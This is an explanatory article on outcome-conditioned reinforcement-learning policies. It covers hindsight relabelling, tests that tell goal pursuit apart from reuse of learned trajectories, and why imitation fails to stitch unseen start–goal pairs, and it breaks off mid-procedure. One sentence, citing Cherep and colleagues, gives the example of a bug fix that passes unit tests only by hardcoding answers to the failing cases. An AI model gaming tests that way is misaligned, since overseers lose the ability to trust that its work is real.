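# How outcome-conditioned policies handle new goals and new environments

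## What is an outcome-conditioned policy, and what counts as new to it?

An outcome-conditioned policy is a model that chooses actions based on the current situation and a commanded outcome. The outcome may be a location for a robot to reach, a score for a game-playing program to earn, or an instruction in ordinary English. Such policies are part of reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning that deals with learning to act. They include many current robot controllers and, on a broad reading, chatbots. They are attractive because a single trained model can follow many commands. It is much less settled how well they handle commands and environments absent from training, partly because a policy can succeed on a new command for different reasons.

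### Basic terms

A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as the squares of a game board or the images from a robot's cameras. An *action* is the move the model makes in that state. The *environment* then produces the next state and, in many tasks, a *reward*, a number that scores the step. A *trajectory* is a recorded sequence of states, actions and any rewards, and a *fragment* is a contiguous part of one. The *return* is the total reward collected over a trajectory.

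A *policy* is a rule for picking actions, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. An outcome-conditioned policy, $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, also takes the commanded outcome $g$ as input, so it can pick different actions in the same state when $g$ differs.

### Training by relabelling

Imitation is the simplest way to train such a policy, but it needs examples of the right action for each command. Recordings seldom supply them, since a robot that sets out for one place often ends up in another. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates a solution with a hockey shot. The puck misses the net on the right side, but the same movement would have been correct for a net further to the right. *Hindsight relabelling* replaces the commanded outcome with one that the trajectory reached.

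Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, gave the name outcome-conditioned behavioral cloning (OCBC) to methods that combine relabelling with plain imitation. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a recorded state $s$ and the action $a$ that followed it.
2. Pick an outcome $g$ that the same trajectory reached later. In the common version for goals, $g$ is a random later state.
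3. Treat $a$ as the right action in $s$ under the command $g$.
4. Repeat across the data, adjusting the policy to maximize $\mathbb{E}[\log \pi(a \mid s, g)]$, the average log-probability it gives to the recorded actions.

Suppose a household robot sets out for the attic and gets lost. It goes east from the hall to the kitchen, south from the kitchen to the pantry, and down from the pantry to the cellar. Relabelling turns this failed trip into six training examples. Going east from the hall counts as correct for reaching the kitchen, the pantry and the cellar. Going south from the kitchen counts as correct for reaching the pantry and the cellar, and going down from the pantry counts as correct for reaching the cellar. This requires no reward function or estimate of how good a state is.

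Relabelling is valid because, as Andrychowicz and colleagues point out, the command influences which actions the robot takes but not what those actions lead to. Going east from the hall takes the robot to the kitchen whatever it was told to do. However, relabelling discards the run's evidence about how not to reach the attic, and OCBC never uses it. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) aims to correct this omission.

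What the policy learns, strictly speaking, is a prediction: if a recorded run passed through $s$ and later reached $g$, which action did it probably take at $s$? Eysenbach and colleagues use Bayes' rule to write the answer as

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) \propto p(g \mid s, a)\,\beta(a \mid s),$$

where $\beta$ is the behavior in the recordings and $p(g \mid s, a)$ measures how likely $g$ is to follow from $a$. An action can therefore score well because it leads to the outcome, or merely because it is common in the data. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, gives a case where habit wins almost completely. The recorded behavior picks evenly between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. A policy that imitates only the successes picks the better option 50.5% of the time, which lifts its success rate from 50% to 50.005%. Always picking the better option would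 give 50.5%.

Russo also proves that exact imitation of successes never does worse than the behavior that produced them. The guarantee does not cover data from a policy that was already following several commands, because pooling its runs mixes actions taken for different purposes. Eysenbach and colleagues construct an example with one state and two tasks in which the relabelled policy earns about 13% less than the policy that collected the data.

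Most of these ideas are older than the name OCBC. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) trained one network to estimate long-term reward for any pair of state and goal, and showed that it could generalize to unseen goals. Hindsight relabelling followed in 2017 as an aid to ordinary RL. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed feeding in the desired reward as a command instead of predicting rewards. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) did this with the kind of network that underlies language models. *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) then found that a plain two-layer network was competitive with much more elaborate methods.

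### Forms of command

A goal state is the most literal command. In one test by Emmons and colleagues, a simulated four-legged robot receives a location in a maze and has to walk there.

A commanded return is less direct, because it specifies how much reward the agent should collect but not what it should do. The user of a Decision Transformer states a desired total, and the program subtracts each reward from it as the agent receives it. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) adds a time limit to the command and shows its effect in a toy environment with four states. From the starting state, one action earns 2 points and leads to a state where the agent loses 1 point on the next step. The other action earns 1 point and ends the episode. To get 2 points in one step, the agent should take the first action, and to get 1 point in one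 step, it should take the second. To get 1 point in two steps, it should take the first action again, gaining 2 points and then losing 1.

Commands can also name a skill to perform or a constraint to satisfy. *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?* (Ajay, Du and colleagues, 2022) conditions a diffusion model, a type of model better known for generating images, on such labels.

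A command can also be a sentence. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motions. One example is π0.7, from the company Physical Intelligence (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*, 2026). Besides instructions such as "open the fridge door", it accepts pictures of the scene a few moments ahead and a quality score from 1 to 5, so it combines several of the kinds of command above. Its training objective has the same form as OCBC's, but human annotators write its instructions, whereas OCBC takes its labels from the trajectory.

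An instruction-tuned language model is a text generator trained further on written instructions paired with suitable responses. It also fits the definition if the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), as in Russo's account of text generation. The instruction is then $g$.

### How information passes between trajectories

Many RL methods, unlike OCBC, learn *values*, which are estimates of the return to expect from a state. Monte Carlo (MC) learning waits for the end of the trajectory and moves the estimate towards the return $G$ that actually followed:

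$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[G - V(s)].$$

Temporal-difference (TD) learning moves it towards the next reward $r$ plus the current estimate for the next state $s'$:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)].$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* in Sutton and Barto's RL textbook describes a commuter who moves to a new office but still joins the highway at the same place. TD learning can reuse everything the commuter knows about the highway, while MC learning has to form its estimate for the new office from complete drives home.

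We can show the same thing with numbers using the household robot. Its data now includes a second run, from the study through the kitchen to the terrace. Reaching the cellar is worth 1 and everything else 0, with no discounting. MC learning values the study at 0, because the only run from the study never reached the cellar. TD learning values the kitchen at 0.5, because one of the two recorded visits led to the cellar. It gives the study the same value, since the run from the study went to the kitchen. TD learning therefore combines information from both runs through the room they share. OCBC resembles MC learning here because it takes each label from the same trajectory as the action, so none of its examples pairs the study with the cellar.

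Trajectories in a small example can easily share a room, but in other environments they may not meet. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) compares an ant crawling on a sheet of paper, which often crosses its own path, with a fly in an empty room, which rarely does. When trajectories never quite meet, applying what is learned from one to another depends on the network giving similar values to similar states.

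### Six kinds of novelty

"New" can mean at least six things for a policy of this type.

1. *A new goal.* A robot arm has only ever pushed boxes to the left half of a table, and the command is a spot on the right half.
2. *A familiar start and a familiar goal that never occurred together.* The study and the cellar are an example. Reaching the goal by way of connecting pieces is what researchers call stitching, or combinatorial generalization.
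3. *A return above the data.* The best recorded episode earned 100 points and the command is 150. Srivastava and colleagues stretch commands routinely to gather fresh experience: they draw the desired return from a range that starts at the mean of the best stored episodes and ends one standard deviation higher.
4. *Several conditions at once.* Ajay and colleagues train on one constraint or skill at a time and then command several together.
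5. *A new type of instruction.* A language model whose tuning covered translation and summarizing receives its first request to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A reworded request for a summary would not qualify.
6. *A new environment.* Ai and colleagues put their robots to work in kitchens and bedrooms that the training data did not include.

Real tests often combine new goals with new environments. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen may also receive an unfamiliar instruction, and if it fails, we can't tell from the failure alone which of the two was the cause.

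### Why a random test set is not enough

Machine learning researchers usually test a model on held-out examples, a random part of the data that they keep out of training. This is a weak test for an outcome-conditioned policy because a held-out trajectory comes from the same process as the training data. A single run connected its start and goal, its return is in the usual range, its label is of a usual kind, and the rooms are the same. A program that copied the most similar recorded run could score well.

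A test goal can be absent from the training data and still be the same kind of goal as those in it. Andrychowicz and colleagues use a puzzle in which the policy flips bits until a string matches a random target. With 50 bits there are more than $10^{15}$ targets, so nearly every test target is one the network never saw in training, though it is the same kind of target. Bortkiewicz and colleagues therefore classify unseen start–goal pairs from the training generator as "no stitching". More data from the same source may not cover every pair of familiar states. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) shows that some pairs can be missing even from an infinite dataset, because none of the policies that collected the data ever goes from one state to the other. The paper also examines D4RL, a standard collection of RL datasets often thought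 to test such pairs, and finds that the supposedly unseen pairs do appear in the data.

A high score on a familiar test can hide poor generalization. The best robot models now exceed 98% on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated manipulation tasks. But *MESA* (Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all current robot models score close to zero on variants that keep LIBERO's training data but change the test. On the paper's own two-arm benchmark, the VLA π0.5 succeeded in 68.7% of trials on tasks like those in training and 18.6% on tasks with unseen categories of object. This difference of about 50 percentage points is a *generalization gap*.

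GPT-6.1-Sol, a general-purpose language model that controlled the arms without any training on the benchmark, scored 41.2% on the first task list and 52.4% on the second. This is evidence that the second list is not harder than the first. However, the model is better at picking and placing than at handing objects over, so a different mix of tasks could account for some of its rise.

### Pursuit or reuse

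A policy that reliably gets from the hall to the cellar can be described in two ways. In *flexible pursuit*, the policy changes its actions to bring about the commanded outcome when the command, the start or the obstacles differ from training. In *trajectory reuse*, the policy produces action sequences learned in a familiar context because the present context or command resembles it. Both descriptions predict the same moves in the familiar house (east, south and down), so further successes there cannot distinguish between the two.

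Suppose the kitchen door is now shut, in plain view of the robot's cameras, but the robot can still reach the cellar's outside steps through the garden, as it did in other recorded runs. Under flexible pursuit, the robot should go through the garden, whereas under trajectory reuse it should push east against the door. The answer may differ between kinds of novelty, since a policy could handle new goals and still fail when someone moves a wall.

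## How can a test separate pursuit of a goal from reuse of learned trajectories?

The shut kitchen door separates flexible pursuit of a goal from reuse of learned trajectories, but it doesn't separate two forms of reuse. A robot's policy may repeat what it learned in a similar scene, regardless of its instructions. It may instead repeat what it learned under a similar command, which lets the robot follow instructions as long as everything is in its usual place.

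### Three hypotheses about success, and a fourth about failure

Suppose a robot arm has learned two tasks by imitation. In one scene it picks up a can of soup from the left of a table, and in another it picks up a carton of milk from the right. The soup scene also contains a carton of milk, which stands at the back and which the arm never touched in training. Three hypotheses could explain why the arm succeeds when a user asks for the soup:

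1. *Scene replay.* The arm recognizes the scene, performs the task that usually goes with it and ignores the command.
2. *Command retrieval.* The arm matches the command to the most similar one from training and produces the fragments that went with it.
3. *Pursuit.* The arm selects actions for their effect on the commanded outcome, so it has to combine the command with the current scene.

Scene replay is a policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ that ignores the command. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe an idealized form of command retrieval as $\pi(a \mid k(g))$, where $k(g)$ is the training command closest to $g$. They point out that in much robot data the command alone identifies the task, and often the scene alone does too. When both do, scene replay, command retrieval and goal pursuit fit the demonstrations equally well, and more demonstrations of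 the same kind don't change this.

A policy may also fail because it pursues the goal incompetently. The arm may aim for the right carton and drop it, or misjudge where it is. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through mazes drawn in text. Its moves got worse as the mazes grew larger and had more walls. They also trained a separate network to reconstruct a rough map of the maze from the model's internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the reconstructed map. This suggests that many errors came from the model's inaccurate picture of the maze. Chance probably accounts for some of the 58%, though, because two of the four possible moves are often correct in an open grid.

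### What each hypothesis predicts

The table applies the interventions to the arm and, where a route matters, to the household robot.

| Intervention | Scene replay | Command retrieval | Pursuit | What it separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the milk in the soup scene | Reaches left, for the soup | Reaches right, where the milk stood in its own scene | Reaches for the milk at the back | All three |
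| Blank or scramble the command | Picks up the soup as usual | Finds no good match, so behaves erratically or falls back on a default | No firm prediction | Can refute scene replay but not confirm it |
| Move the soup and ask for it | Reaches left | Reaches left | Reaches for the new place | Pursuit from both kinds of reuse |
| Remove the soup and ask for it | Reaches left | Reaches left | Searches or stops | Can expose reuse but not confirm pursuit |
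| Block the usual path | Pushes against the obstacle | Pushes against the obstacle | Takes another route | Pursuit from both kinds of reuse |
| Pair a familiar start with a familiar goal for the first time (study to cellar) | Takes the usual run from the study, to the terrace | Has no cellar run that starts in the study, but may succeed if it happens to enter the kitchen | Goes through the kitchen to the cellar | Scene replay from pursuit; retrieval only in part |
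| Lengthen the horizon | Goes astray where the usual run ends | Continues while stored fragments fit | Continues, with growing errors | Scene replay from the other two |
| Change the dynamics (reverse the steering) | Makes the usual motions, with the wrong effect | Makes the usual motions, with the wrong effect | Changes its motions to restore the outcome | Pursuit from both kinds of reuse, if the policy can detect the change |

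The most informative test is a *counterfactual instruction*, a feasible command in a familiar scene that training paired with a different command. An example is asking for the milk in a scene where training asked for the soup. Each hypothesis then predicts a reach to a different place, as long as the milk is away from its usual place. Otherwise, retrieval and pursuit would lead to the same reach. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of test to resolve an ambiguity in experiments where a robot arm kept returning to the place an object used to occupy. When someone moves the soup from its usual place on the left and asks for it, either the scene or the command could cause a reach to the left, because training paired both with that reach.

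How far the target moves also matters. In nine trials, Chen and colleagues swapped the target with another object, then shifted the other object from the target's old position. The arm tracked the shifted object instead of the target every time. A policy can therefore steer by sight and still choose its target by retrieval, so following a target that moves a few centimetres is weak evidence that the policy is pursuing a goal.

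Blank commands and missing targets have no single right response. A policy that does its usual task without an instruction might still follow one when given it. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze with no cheese. Nothing it does can bring it closer to cheese, so its search looks the same as aimless wandering.

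A robot can also succeed on a new pair of start and goal by reusing learned trajectories. Suppose it is told to go from the study to the cellar. The only recorded run that starts in the study goes to the kitchen, so the robot can reach the kitchen by repeating that run, then make the south turn it learned to associate with the command "cellar". It can do this without working out that the kitchen is on the way.

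Many robustness tests reword the instruction or repaint the objects instead of using any of these interventions. The correct action stays the same, so all three hypotheses predict success. Chen and colleagues therefore report these changes separately from those that require a different action.

### Acting differently when actions have different effects

The blocked-path test uses a criterion from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent, because it would change its price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price.

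Their main example is a mouse on the middle one of three icy squares. The mouse moves the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70,$$

and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. Now suppose the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the way it chooses only a quarter of the time. The two probabilities trade places. A mouse that chose right in order to get the cheese should now choose left, once it knows about the ice, whereas a mouse with a habit of going right will carry on.

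Shutting the kitchen door changes the effect of an action in the same way, because going east now leaves the robot in the hall. The command and the cellar stay the same, so the detour through the garden is the kind of adaptation the criterion requires.

The door test does not match the formal criterion exactly. Kenton and colleagues say that a learned policy generally fails the formal criterion once training has ended, because its rule for choosing actions can no longer adapt. On their account, the agent is the policy together with its training process. A fixed rule can still pass the door test if the door is visible and the rule responds to it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) notes that the formal procedure can also give different results for essentially the same system, depending on which variables the modeller includes in the causal diagram. The door test avoids this problem because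 it needs only a record of what the robot did.

The policy must be able to detect the change, however. If someone invisibly reverses the steering, a policy that sees only the current image will make the same mistake whether it is pursuing a goal or reusing learned trajectories. A policy with memory can at least learn from the mistake. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave language-model agents three groups of interchangeable tools, only one of which worked reliably at a time, and changed the working group without notice during 90-turn sessions. Each session branched at the later changes, and one branch kept the same group working as a control. DeepSeek-V4-Pro sent 86% of its tool calls to the working group when nothing changed, but only 40% after a switch to a group that had not worked before.

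### Controls

The predictions in the table apply only if the test case is absent from the training data, so that has to be checked. In D4RL, for instance, the training data turned out to contain the supposedly unseen pairs. Training on near-copies of the test case can also produce high scores without generalization. Policies tested on SimplerEnv, a simulated robot benchmark, are usually trained on data from real robots, so a high score looks like generalization. But in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network for each task on simulated demonstrations recorded under conditions very close to those of the official test. Together these networks succeeded in 91 of 96 trials, compared with 92 of 96 for a far larger model with broad training.

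An audit can also compare the policy's behavior with its data. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, trained a diffusion model on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup and scored each action sequence it produced as

$$S = 1 - \frac{d(\text{new}, \text{nearest})}{d(\text{nearest}, \text{second nearest})},$$

where $d$ is the average distance between two sequences, and "nearest" and "second nearest" refer to the training sequences closest to the new one. A perfect replay scores 1 and a path halfway between two demonstrations scores 0.5. The policy almost exactly reproduced a training sequence in every condition, even when the experimenters showed it a picture of a cat. An explicit lookup table performed about as well on small datasets. This is good evidence of scene replay, but from a policy with one task and very little data, and the experimenters themselves expect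 that much larger datasets could produce real generalization.

A tester can rule out incompetence by checking that the policy has mastered each part of the task alone. If the arm picks up the milk in 90% of trials and places it correctly in 80%, we should expect about 72% success on the whole task, assuming independent errors. Only a success rate below 72% needs another explanation. The tester can also hold difficulty constant. Arghal and colleagues reflected and rotated their mazes, or swapped the start with the goal, which kept the shortest path the same length. The model did about equally well on the altered mazes, so its performance did not depend on particular layouts.

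Scoring contact with the right object separately from task completion helps distinguish a bad choice from a clumsy grip. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) record whether the gripper touches the requested object, regardless of what happens next. Zhang and colleagues record where the gripper first closes. They also noticed that in two of their five tasks, the moved object stood where another task's object had stood in training, so the arm could have reached it by reusing a learned trajectory. Excluding those cases lowered the robot model π0.5's correct reaches from 42 to 29 in 200 trials.

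The last control is to record what the policy does when it doesn't follow the command. Fang and colleagues count how often the robot carries out the scene's original task. Chen and colleagues labelled 381 trials of π0.5 and found familiar behavior in 69% and incoherent movement in only 4%. If incompetence were the main cause of failure, we would expect fewer fluent performances of the wrong task.

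Such records are also useful for successful trials. In one set of mazes, Arghal and colleagues placed a key that opened nothing. The model reached the goal in 99% of trials but picked up the key in 17%, perhaps because keys usually lead to progress in games.

### Why a success rate cannot identify the hypothesis

Suppose a benchmark has 100 trials. Sixty are familiar, twenty ask for a different object that stands in its usual place, and twenty ask for a familiar object that someone has moved. Three policies differ in how they choose a target and in how often they manage to pick it up:

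| Policy | Familiar (60) | Different object (20) | Moved object (20) | Total successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene replay, 100% reliable grip | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Command retrieval, 75% reliable grip | 45 | 15 | 0 | 60 |
| Pursuit, 60% reliable grip | 36 | 12 | 12 | 60 |

All three score 60%. If the benchmark had only familiar trials, the policy that ignores commands would score highest. This can happen in practice. Jiang and colleagues nearly matched the best published results on most of LIBERO with a small network that cannot read instructions and receives only a code for each task.

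Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue for this reason that systems with behavior need behavioral tests. They borrow the term *equifinality* for cases where different processes reach the same result. In one of their examples, two bug fixes pass every unit test, but one only hardcodes the answers to the failing cases. In their notation, a metric $M$ does not identify a property $\phi$ if two policies have $M(\pi_A) = M(\pi_B)$ but $\phi(\pi_A) \neq \phi(\pi_B)$. A behavioral test adds a measurement $B$ that differs between the two policies. In the table above, $M$ is the total and $B$ is the breakdown by type of trial.

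Cherep and colleagues would keep benchmarks, which they consider effective when the score identifies the property of interest. They also caution that failing to detect a capacity does not show that it is absent.

### The objection from memorized cases

A lookup table could pass any finite list of tests. A robot that goes around a shut door, finds soup that has been moved and copes with reversed steering might have stored a response to each case. Arghal and colleagues note that experiments on behavior can identify an agent's goal in principle, but only under strong assumptions that language-model agents are unlikely to meet, such as optimal choices and perfect generalization to new environments. Rajcic and Søgaard go further and deny that goal-directedness can be an objective measure at all. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and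 however precisely we specify the goal, an even more precise description will fit the same behavior.

The objection is logically correct, but it is weaker when applied to a particular trained policy, because the entries in that policy's table must come from its training data. If an audit finds no shut doors in the data, stored responses to shut doors cannot explain the detour. Such an audit is realistic for a robot trained on a few thousand known demonstrations, but much harder for a language model trained on a large part of the web.

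Drawing tests at random after training also helps. A policy whose stored cases cover half of all possible layouts has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing ten independent draws. Fixed tests lack this protection. The standard test on CALVIN, a benchmark in which a robot attempts chains of five tasks, always starts the blocks in the same positions. When Jiang and colleagues drew new positions from the range that the training data covers, the average number of tasks that the robot model X-VLA completed fell from 4.17 to 3.14.

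## Why does imitation fail on starts and goals never seen together?

The household robot has no recorded trip from the study to the cellar, and more recordings of the same kind won't necessarily include one. Ghugare and colleagues explain why and argue that there is no good reason to expect imitation to make up for the missing trip.

Researchers use "stitching" for several abilities, including finding a short route that is rare in the data and improving on the policies that collected the data. Ghugare and colleagues study only the kind that the trip to the cellar requires. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *OGBench*, call this kind "goal stitching" and point out that a policy needs it even when every recording is flawless. For example, the data may contain perfect demonstrations of a robot arm moving one block at a time, but none of it moving two blocks in a row.

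### Several policies, one dataset

A dataset may combine recordings from several people, or from one person following several instructions. Ghugare and colleagues represent the person or instruction with a hidden context $h$. Each recording starts with a random draw of $h$, and the policy $\beta_h$ acts until the recording ends. The dataset keeps the states and actions but not $h$.

Now suppose someone pools all the recordings and trains a single policy to imitate them, without any command. In each state, this *mixture policy* takes each action as often as the recordings do:

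$$\beta(a \mid s) = \sum_h \beta_h(a \mid s)\, p(h \mid s),$$

where $p(h \mid s)$ is the share of visits to $s$ that come from context $h$. By a classic theorem, the mixture policy visits every state as often, on average, as the policies that collected the data. It is tempting to conclude that it also connects the same starts with the same goals, but it may not.

The paper's counterexample has five states. One policy goes right from state 1 to state 3 and right again to state 4. The other goes up from state 2 to state 3 and up again to state 5. Each policy supplies half of the recordings, so half of the recorded actions at state 3 are "right" and half are "up". The mixture policy therefore chooses evenly between them. From state 2, it goes up to state 3 and then reaches state 4 half the time, although no recording goes from state 2 to state 4.

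| Start and end | Share of recorded runs | Share of the mixture policy's runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 to 5 | 0% | 25% |
| 2 to 4 | 0% | 25% |
| 2 to 5 | 50% | 25% |

In both columns, half of the runs start at state 1 and half end at state 4. The columns differ only in which starts are paired with which ends. Adding a million more recordings would not change the two zeros, because neither policy ever goes from state 2 to state 4 or from state 1 to state 5.

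The zeros arise because each policy always follows its own route through state 3. If a single policy had collected all the data and chosen at random there, a quarter of the recordings would run from 2 to 4. Short recordings can also produce zeros. If every recording stopped after one step, none would connect 2 with 4, even under that single policy.

### The definition

Ghugare and colleagues define combinatorial generalization as the difference between two averages:

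$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{s \sim p_+^{\beta}(s),\; g \sim p_+^{\beta}(g \mid s)}\big[f(s,g)\big]}_{\text{test}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{h \sim p(h),\; s \sim p_+^{\beta_h}(s),\; g \sim p_+^{\beta_h}(g \mid s)}\big[f(s,g)\big]}_{\text{training}}.$$

Here $f(s,g)$ measures how well the trained policy gets from $s$ to $g$, such as its success rate. The distribution $p_+(g \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent is at $g$ at a random time after it was at $s$, with later times weighted less. The test average is over starts and goals drawn from the mixture policy. In the training average, a context is drawn first, and then both the start and the goal come from that context's policy, as in OCBC.

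This measure is the generalization gap with its sign reversed, so a policy that does equally well on both kinds of pair scores zero, and one that can't stitch gets a negative score. If we count only the first and last states of the runs in the table, a policy that always succeeds on the two recorded pairs and always fails on the two new ones scores 100% in training and 50% in the test, a difference of −50 percentage points. It still scores 50% in the test because half of the test pairs are recorded ones. Testing only new pairs gives a clearer picture, and Ghugare and colleagues tested their policies this way.

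They also prove a lemma: for some sets of data-collecting policies, the training and test distributions of state–goal pairs differ. The pair (2, 4) is the proof. The recordings give it probability 0. Under the mixture policy, the chance of drawing state 2 as the start is $(1-\gamma)/2$, and the chance of then drawing state 4 as the goal is $\gamma^2/2$. Multiplying them gives

$$\frac{\gamma^2(1-\gamma)}{4},$$

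which is about 2% when the discount $\gamma$ is 0.9.

### The missing label

Relabelling turns the two kinds of run into six kinds of training example:

| State | Commanded goal | Action to imitate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | right |
| 1 | 4 | right |
| 3 | 4 | right |
| 2 | 3 | up |
| 2 | 5 | up |
| 3 | 5 | up |

No example pairs state 2 with goal 4, so the training objective has no term for that pair, and the policy can do anything there without affecting its training score. Bayes' rule doesn't determine the action either, because the probability of reaching 4 from 2 is zero in these recordings. The examples also fit two rules that conflict for this pair. The action is always "up" in state 2 and always "right" under goal 4, but only "up" takes the agent towards state 4.

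Dynamic programming, which builds the value of a state from the values of the states after it, can supply the answer. TD learning is the form of it that works from recorded steps. Let reaching state 4 be worth 1 and everything else 0, with no discounting:

1. The recorded step from 3 to 4 gives "right" at state 3 a value of 1. "Up" at state 3 leads to state 5 and has a value of 0.
2. State 3 gets a value of 0.5 if the method averages over the recorded actions, or 1 if it assumes the best one.
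3. The recorded step from 2 to 3 passes this value back, even though its run ended at state 5, so "up" at state 2 is worth 0.5 or 1.

Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, argue that imitation is weak here because it has no built-in assumption that the data come from a Markov decision process. In such a process, the future depends on the present state and the actions taken from there, not on how the agent reached that state. TD learning uses this assumption in every update.

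The calculation gives no value for going right at state 2, because the recordings never include that action. In a table that starts at zero, "up" would have the highest value, but a neural network might wrongly assign "right" a high value. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) warn in *D4RL* that value estimates can diverge when a method learns from an expert's recordings without collecting data of its own. So dynamic programming supplies the missing information, but it doesn't guarantee a good policy.

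Supervised learning comes with guarantees for test cases drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and the lemma shows that these guarantees do not apply here. It does not prove that OCBC must fail, because a network could still happen to extend its training examples in the right way. Experiments are needed to find out whether networks do this, and the standard benchmark was not well suited to testing it.

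### The problem with the D4RL mazes

Fu and colleagues designed the mazes in D4RL partly to test stitching. Imitation methods did well on these mazes, and the Decision Transformer paper claimed that its method could do some stitching.

This is weak evidence because of how Fu and colleagues collected the data. In the simplest mazes, a planner chose a random goal, a controller followed the planned route there, and then the planner chose another goal. One long recording could therefore connect many parts of the maze. Ghugare and colleagues compared where the data-collecting policies started and finished with the starts and goals in the test, and found that most of the supposedly unseen test pairs were in the training distribution. They also found that the recorded direction of travel often depended only on location. In the top row of the smallest maze, for example, the agent always moved right,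 so a policy could choose the correct action there without using the goal.

Park and colleagues accept this criticism and list the D4RL ant mazes as not testing stitching. But Lei, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization*, say the same mazes lack complete trajectories from the test start to the test goal. Ghugare and colleagues' diagram shows which regions the policies travelled between but not the individual trajectories, so settling the disagreement would require counting trajectories.

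### Results in the rebuilt mazes

Ghugare and colleagues collected new data in three D4RL mazes, keeping the original layouts. The agent is a ball in the "point" version and a simulated four-legged robot in the "ant" version. Each data-collecting policy travelled between random places within its own region, and the regions overlapped only slightly. Because starts and goals were random, an agent in the top row now moved left in some recordings and right in others. To test the trained policies, they commanded goals in a different region from the start, using two to six start-goal pairs per maze.

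Decision Transformer, adapted to take goals instead of returns, performed poorly in the rebuilt mazes across five training runs with different random seeds. So did RvS, the plain network that had done well on earlier benchmarks. Lei and colleagues later reran both methods on these datasets and also found them weak, especially in the smallest and largest point mazes.

In *OGBench*, Park and colleagues provide a larger test with two kinds of recording. The long recordings come from an agent that travels to one random goal after another. The short ones cover at most four cells of the maze, so a policy may have to join up to eight of them to reach a test goal. Goal-conditioned cloning, the version of OCBC that uses goal states, had these success rates:

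| Agent and recordings | Medium maze | Large maze | Giant maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, long | 9% | 29% | 1% |
| Point, short | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| Ant, long | 29% | 24% | 0% |
| Ant, short | 45% | 3% | 0% |

In the large mazes, success falls sharply when the recordings are short, which fits the theory. But in the medium mazes, cloning does better with short recordings, even though they connect fewer distant places. One possible reason is that relabelling a long recording may pair an action with a place that the agent reached much later, after pursuing several other goals, so the action is a poor example of how to get there. In the giant mazes, cloning fails with either kind of recording, so low success on distant goals is not by itself evidence of a failure to stitch. The rebuilt mazes test stitching more directly because their starts and goals come from separate regions.

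### Ten times more data, and more layers

Ghugare and colleagues trained Decision Transformer on 10 million recorded steps from the point mazes, ten times the original number, but its success on new start-goal pairs improved little. This suggests that a shortage of examples isn't the problem. We would expect this result from the five-state example, because the extra data came from the same policies and left the same pairs unconnected.

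Adding layers to the network had no effect either. This result is narrower because the original network had only three layers and was tiny by the standards of language models. More layers do not add a label for the missing pair, but a larger network might generalize differently from the existing labels. Later work has examined scale in other settings. In these mazes, changing the training examples helped more than adding data or layers.

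### Temporal data augmentation

In image recognition, engineers often train a network on cropped copies of each picture so that it will cope with cropped pictures later. Ghugare and colleagues apply the same idea to goals, creating examples whose state and goal come from different trajectories:

1. Before training, sort all the recorded states into clusters of nearby states. The experiments used 20 to 80 clusters, depending on the maze.
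2. Draw an ordinary OCBC example with state $s$, action $a$ and goal $g$.
3. With probability one half, pick a random state $w$ from the same cluster as $g$. This is the *waypoint*, and it may belong to another trajectory.
4. Pick a random state that comes after $w$ in the waypoint's trajectory, and make it the new goal $\tilde{g}$.
5. Train the policy to take action $a$ in state $s$ under the command $\tilde{g}$.

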